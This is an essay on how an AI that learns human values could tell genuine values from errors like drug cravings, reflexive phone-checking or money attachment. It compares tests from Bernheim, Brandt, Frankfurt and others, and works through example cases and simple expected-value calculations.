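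Bernheim and Rangel accept that a cue may change preferences as well as attention, but they leave this out to keep their model simple. If a craving makes a drug worth more to a person at that moment, for example because taking it would bring relief, the preferences she has when calm don't cover everything that matters to her.

Calm people can also misjudge their future cravings. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) cites an experiment in which long-term heroin users priced a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, although both groups were choosing for the same future occasion. An AI that inferred people's values only from their calm choices would repeat this error.

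### Is a craving a desire or a malfunction?

In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2014), the philosopher Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge describe a craving as both a real desire and the result of a malfunction. They don't think it makes people act automatically. Smokers wait until a flight is over, and addicted pilots and anaesthetists are remarkably good at giving up when they face random drug tests and could lose their jobs. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that people in a hot mode always take the drug.

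On this account, a craving is hard to reason away because it is a desire for the drug itself and doesn't depend on expecting pleasure from it. Someone who wants to visit St Petersburg will lose interest if she decides Moscow would be better. A craving usually doesn't respond to beliefs in this way, and it leads to action unless the person stops it.

Holton and Berridge explain the malfunction by starting with an animal that can eat many foods. It could set its desire for each food to the average of how good the samples have been, using the error-correction rule described earlier with a learning rate of 1 ÷ the number of samples. They propose that dopamine carries each correction to the average, and that the brain attributes that correction to whatever the animal is consuming. A drug that directly stimulates dopamine increases the correction, however good or bad the drug is. Suppose each dose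 is worth 2, and the drug adds 1 to every correction. The true average would stay at 2, but the desire is 3 after one dose, 3.5 after two and 7.5 after ten, and it keeps growing.

An AI can apply this definition of error without first knowing the person's preferences. A desire is suspect if it grew stronger for some reason other than how good its object has been. Holton and Berridge apply the idea to drugs, but it might extend to the gambling urges of Parkinson's patients. The saver's desire would probably pass this test, because nothing suggests that her learning went wrong.

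A malfunction can produce a desire worth having. If a stroke left a man with a passion for painting, few people would want an AI to discourage him. Normal learning can also produce desires people would rather not have, such as a taste for gossip. So a fault is a reason to look more closely at a desire, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should respect that desire.

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by denying that a craving is an ordinary desire, but an AI would still have to decide how much weight to give the craving. Philosophy News' *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* argues that theories which treat addictive motivation as a desire need revising because of the evidence for incentive sensitization, and describes a motivation that arises directly when the person perceives a cue.

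### Setting suspect choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel later developed a test that relies much less on brain science. *Beyond Revealed Preference* counts one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each, the rule leaves them unranked.

In 2016, Bernheim described how to decide which choices to exclude before applying this rule. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person misunderstands her options or their consequences, given the information she has, and would choose differently if she understood them. His example is American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can tell that this is a mistake without a theory of their preferences.

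Suppose the man with the phone always opens the app after a buzz and never opens it otherwise. If both kinds of choice count, the AI can't tell whether opening the app or leaving it closed is better for him. If it can discard the choices he makes after a buzz, it can conclude that leaving the app closed is better. The AI could ask him after a buzz how likely the message is to matter. If he says 80% and the true figure is 10%, he has misunderstood something. But if he correctly says 10% and opens the app anyway, it's hard to call his choice a mistake by Bernheim's definition.

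Cravings raise the same difficulty. Bernheim discards choices made around drug cues because he argues that the dopamine system measures how well cues predict rewards, and that drugs inflate this measurement. But Holton and Berridge deny that these dopamine signals produce predictions or beliefs. If they are right, a person may crave a drug while knowing exactly what it will do. Bernheim could reply that a craving makes people ignore consequences they know about, which is also a kind of misunderstanding. That reply probably covers many relapses, but it is less convincing for someone who takes the drug while saying it's a mistake.

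Kőszegi and Rabin show how choices can reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads three times, and a woman can choose between two bets on the next flip.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she chooses | $85 | $120 | $102.50 |
| The one she rejects | $120 | $90 | $105 |

If money is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must think that tails is due. An observer who knows this can interpret her other choices correctly. Suppose one bet pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and another pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she prefers the first bet, she must like oranges more, because it pays oranges on the outcome she thinks is more likely. Similarly, an AI could offer the man small bets on whether his next message will matter to him.

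This works only because the observer already knows how she feels about money. Kőszegi and Rabin emphasise that choices alone can never reveal how well off someone is. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man who splits a prize fairly to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else imposed an unfair split in his favour, but he would never choose that split himself.

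The most important part of Bernheim's approach for acquired values is his distinction between *direct judgements*, which are about things a person cares about for their own sake, and *indirect judgements*, which are about the means to them. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has given us reason to doubt only indirect judgements. If the saver wants money for safety, she could be wrong about how much she needs, but if she wants it for its own sake and understands what she is giving up, the AI should defer to her.

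Deferring to people's direct judgements protects them from an AI that would replace those judgements with its own. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, but is always stopped by habit. If no setting would ever lead the man to order salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe the economist. But the same deference would protect a desire that an advertiser had deliberately created, as long as the customer understood the product. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in his 2020 essay *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that concern for people's welfare can sometimes justify overriding even their direct judgements.

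### Desires that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, without praise, threats or pressure from anyone. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if the process would extinguish it.

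Brandt based this on the psychology of conditioning. If people acquire desires by association, thinking about the facts might weaken a desire much as extinction weakens a response to a cue. Conditioning could also explain why knowing a fact isn't enough. A feeling, like a cached value, may not change just because a person learns something new, so she may know that her money is safe without ever connecting this to how she feels about spending it.

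He thought some desires were especially likely to be mistaken. They might rest on false beliefs, or on attitudes taken from parents or culture that the person's own experience wouldn't support. They might generalise from an unusual case, as when someone dislikes all dogs because one bit her. Or they might be exaggerated because the person went without something early in life, which could apply to the saver if she was poor as a child. To test this, she could repeatedly picture how many years her money would last and what a week away with her sister would be like, and see whether her attachment to the balance fades.

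Brandt's test is attractive because it relies on facts and the person's own reactions to them, so nobody else decides what is worth wanting. But vivid thinking can also weaken good motives. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that an honest official who dwelt on everything a bribe could buy might lose his resistance to taking one. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can move people differently depending on how someone presents them. A photograph of the saver's sister might move her even if a graph of her finances did not.

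Drug cravings are a further problem. According to Holton and Berridge, addicted people are in the most danger when they think attentively about drugs, and even imagining the drug can set off a craving. The therapy might therefore strengthen the craving it was supposed to test. If the craving persisted after the person had considered every relevant fact, it would count as rational by Brandt's definition, even if the person desperately wanted to be rid of it.

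### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between desires for things and desires about one's own desires. He described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it. Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but a value learner could use his distinction as a test by asking people, preferably when they are calm, whether they would keep a desire if they could get rid of it.

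This test gives the intuitive answer for the unwilling addict without relying on a theory of dopamine. It also explains why a woman who took up the violin for praise needn't worry about how her love of music began, if she is glad to have it. It leaves the decision to the person whose values are being judged.

The philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about desires should have special authority, since it is only another desire. People also learn what to approve of. Someone whose parents called rest laziness may wish she didn't enjoy resting, and some people who suffered emotional abuse want to be happy but feel they don't deserve it. An AI that always deferred to their disapproval would help enforce judgments they learned from the people who hurt them.

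Some alignment researchers have suggested that an AI should record wanting, liking and approving separately. It would infer wanting from choices, liking from facial expressions, body language or questionnaires, and approving from what people say they prefer. Any combination of the three is possible. For example, many people enjoy a hobby and approve of it but can rarely bring themselves to start.

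The AI would still have to combine the three records to decide. Suppose it gives the man's habit of opening the app after a buzz these scores, where a negative number is a reason to silence the phone.

| | Wanting | Liking | Approving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 6 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Wanting counted at half the scale | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The AI should leave the notifications on according to the first total and silence them according to the second. If it went with the majority of the three scores instead, it should silence them on either scale. The AI can't work out from any fact about the man how many units of wanting equal one unit of approval. Still, keeping separate records has a clear advantage over inferring everything from his choices, because the AI can see the conflict and ask him about it.

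### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the idea that we can find out what people really prefer by removing their errors. They think it treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell distorts choices, but they assume that the agent inside is rational without giving a psychological account of it.

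In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. The median value was $7.12 for the students who already had a mug and $3.12 for the others. Psychologists can explain the difference by people's tendency to give losses more weight than gains, but we can't tell from this which price is correct. In another study, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Even if hunger influenced their choice, it doesn't follow that they really preferred a healthy snack.

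The same objection applies to the man with the phone. Even if an AI could explain exactly how the buzz affects him, it wouldn't follow that his choices in silence are correct. Infante and colleagues do accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, people sometimes pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated, and it seems safe to assume they would rather pay less.

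The hot-mode model is hard to defend against this criticism because the person in the cold mode reasons perfectly, much like the agent Infante and colleagues describe. The criticism is also a problem for Brandt if nobody could complete his therapy, since the AI would then have to guess what an idealised version of the person would want. It is less of a problem for an AI that only asks people what they endorse, as long as the AI doesn't assume that their calm selves are their real selves.

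Bernheim's more recent approach avoids much of the criticism. He doubts that people have true preferences for economists to discover. At any given moment, he says, he might be worried about money, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well things are going. He thinks people combine such feelings only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that they may combine them differently each time.

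His rule can therefore accept inconsistent choices. If someone values an object at $3 in one setting and $5 in another, and understands it equally well in both, Bernheim concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and points out limitations in Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden still maintains that most work of this kind relies on an inner rational agent.

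Bernheim's reply seems to work for his own rule, but the rule often leaves options unranked, including in cases where an AI most needs guidance. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence by distinguishing procedural rationality from *structural rationality*, which is usually understood as having attitudes that fit together. Purifying someone's preferences would then mean making them coherent, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. But coherence alone doesn't favour either option for the man with the phone, who could become coherent by always answering the buzz or by always ignoring it.

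### Four cases

The table applies the four tests to saving money for its own sake, the pull of a drug cue, checking a phone without thinking, and loving a craft first learned for praise. Apart from the drug cue, the sources for the tests mostly don't discuss these cases, so the table extends the tests to them.

| Case | Faulty process | Suspect choices removed | Full information | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
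| Saving for its own sake | Probably a value, since there is no known fault | A value if she understands what she has and what she gives up | A value if it survives, which early poverty makes less certain | A value if she is glad to care about it |
| Drug cue | An error if the drug has inflated the desire | An error if the craving hides the consequences, otherwise unclear | Could count as a value if the craving survives | An error for an unwilling addict, but not for a willing one |
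| Reflexive phone checking | Unclear, since ordinary learning could produce it | An error if he stops whenever he notices and understands | There may be no desire to test | An error if he wishes he did it less |
| Craft first learned for praise | A value | A value | A value if it survives learning that the praise was exaggerated | A value if she is glad to love it |

Love of a craft that began with praise is the easiest case. That origin alone does not count against it under any of the tests. If a potter still loves her work after learning that her teacher flattered her, that love should pass all four.

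The phone case is easier than it looks if the checking really is a habit, because then he has no desire for the AI to respect or correct, and interrupting him should do him little harm. If the buzz attracts him instead, the case is more like the drug cue, except that it involves no drug known to interfere with learning.

The tests differ most on the drug cue and the saver. Under Brandt's test, a craving that the person hates might count as a value, while under Frankfurt's, a willing addict's craving would count even if it has damaged their life. For the saver, the disagreement is partly factual, because she may not know how long her money would last, and the AI could find this out. But if her attachment comes from a poor childhood, Brandt's view gives a reason to doubt it and Bernheim's doesn't. More observation wouldn't resolve that dispute, for much the same reason that behaviour alone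 can't separate values from errors.

### Acting while the tests disagree

An AI can act before choosing one test. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the man's phone checking is an error. Permanently silencing the phone would be worth 3 to him if the checking is an error and −5 if it isn't, and leaving the phone alone is worth 0. Asking him first would subtract 0.5 for the time and annoyance.

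- Silencing the phone without asking is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2.
- Asking first, if his answer settles the matter, is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.3.

So the AI should ask him, even though it thinks the checking is probably an error. His answer may not settle the matter, because the AI is also uncertain about which test to trust. If he says he is happy to check his phone, his answer is decisive for someone who relies on endorsement, but much less so for someone who suspects that the app's designers have exploited his dopamine system.

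The AI should therefore look for actions that do well under several tests. It could deliver his messages together once an hour and let him change this whenever he likes. He would still get the messages if he values them, and fewer buzzes would tempt him if he doesn't. An unwilling addict could ask the AI in advance to keep drug cues away from her. This would respect both what she endorses and what she chooses when no cue is present, and she could change the arrangement later, when she wasn't craving the drug.

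With the saver, the AI could first make sure she knows how long her money would last and what the trip would cost. Bernheim and Brandt would both want her to have this information, and the AI can give it to her without deciding whether loving money is a mistake. It could then ask whether she is glad she cares so much about her balance. If she says she wishes she cared less, the AI has a good reason to suggest the trip again.

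If she understands her situation and is happy with how she feels, the main remaining doubt is whether her attachment would survive Brandt's full therapy. The AI could offer to help her try it, but she should be able to refuse, and she should know how the AI chose the facts. Otherwise the AI could easily end up manipulating her, for example by showing her photographs of beaches until she gives in.
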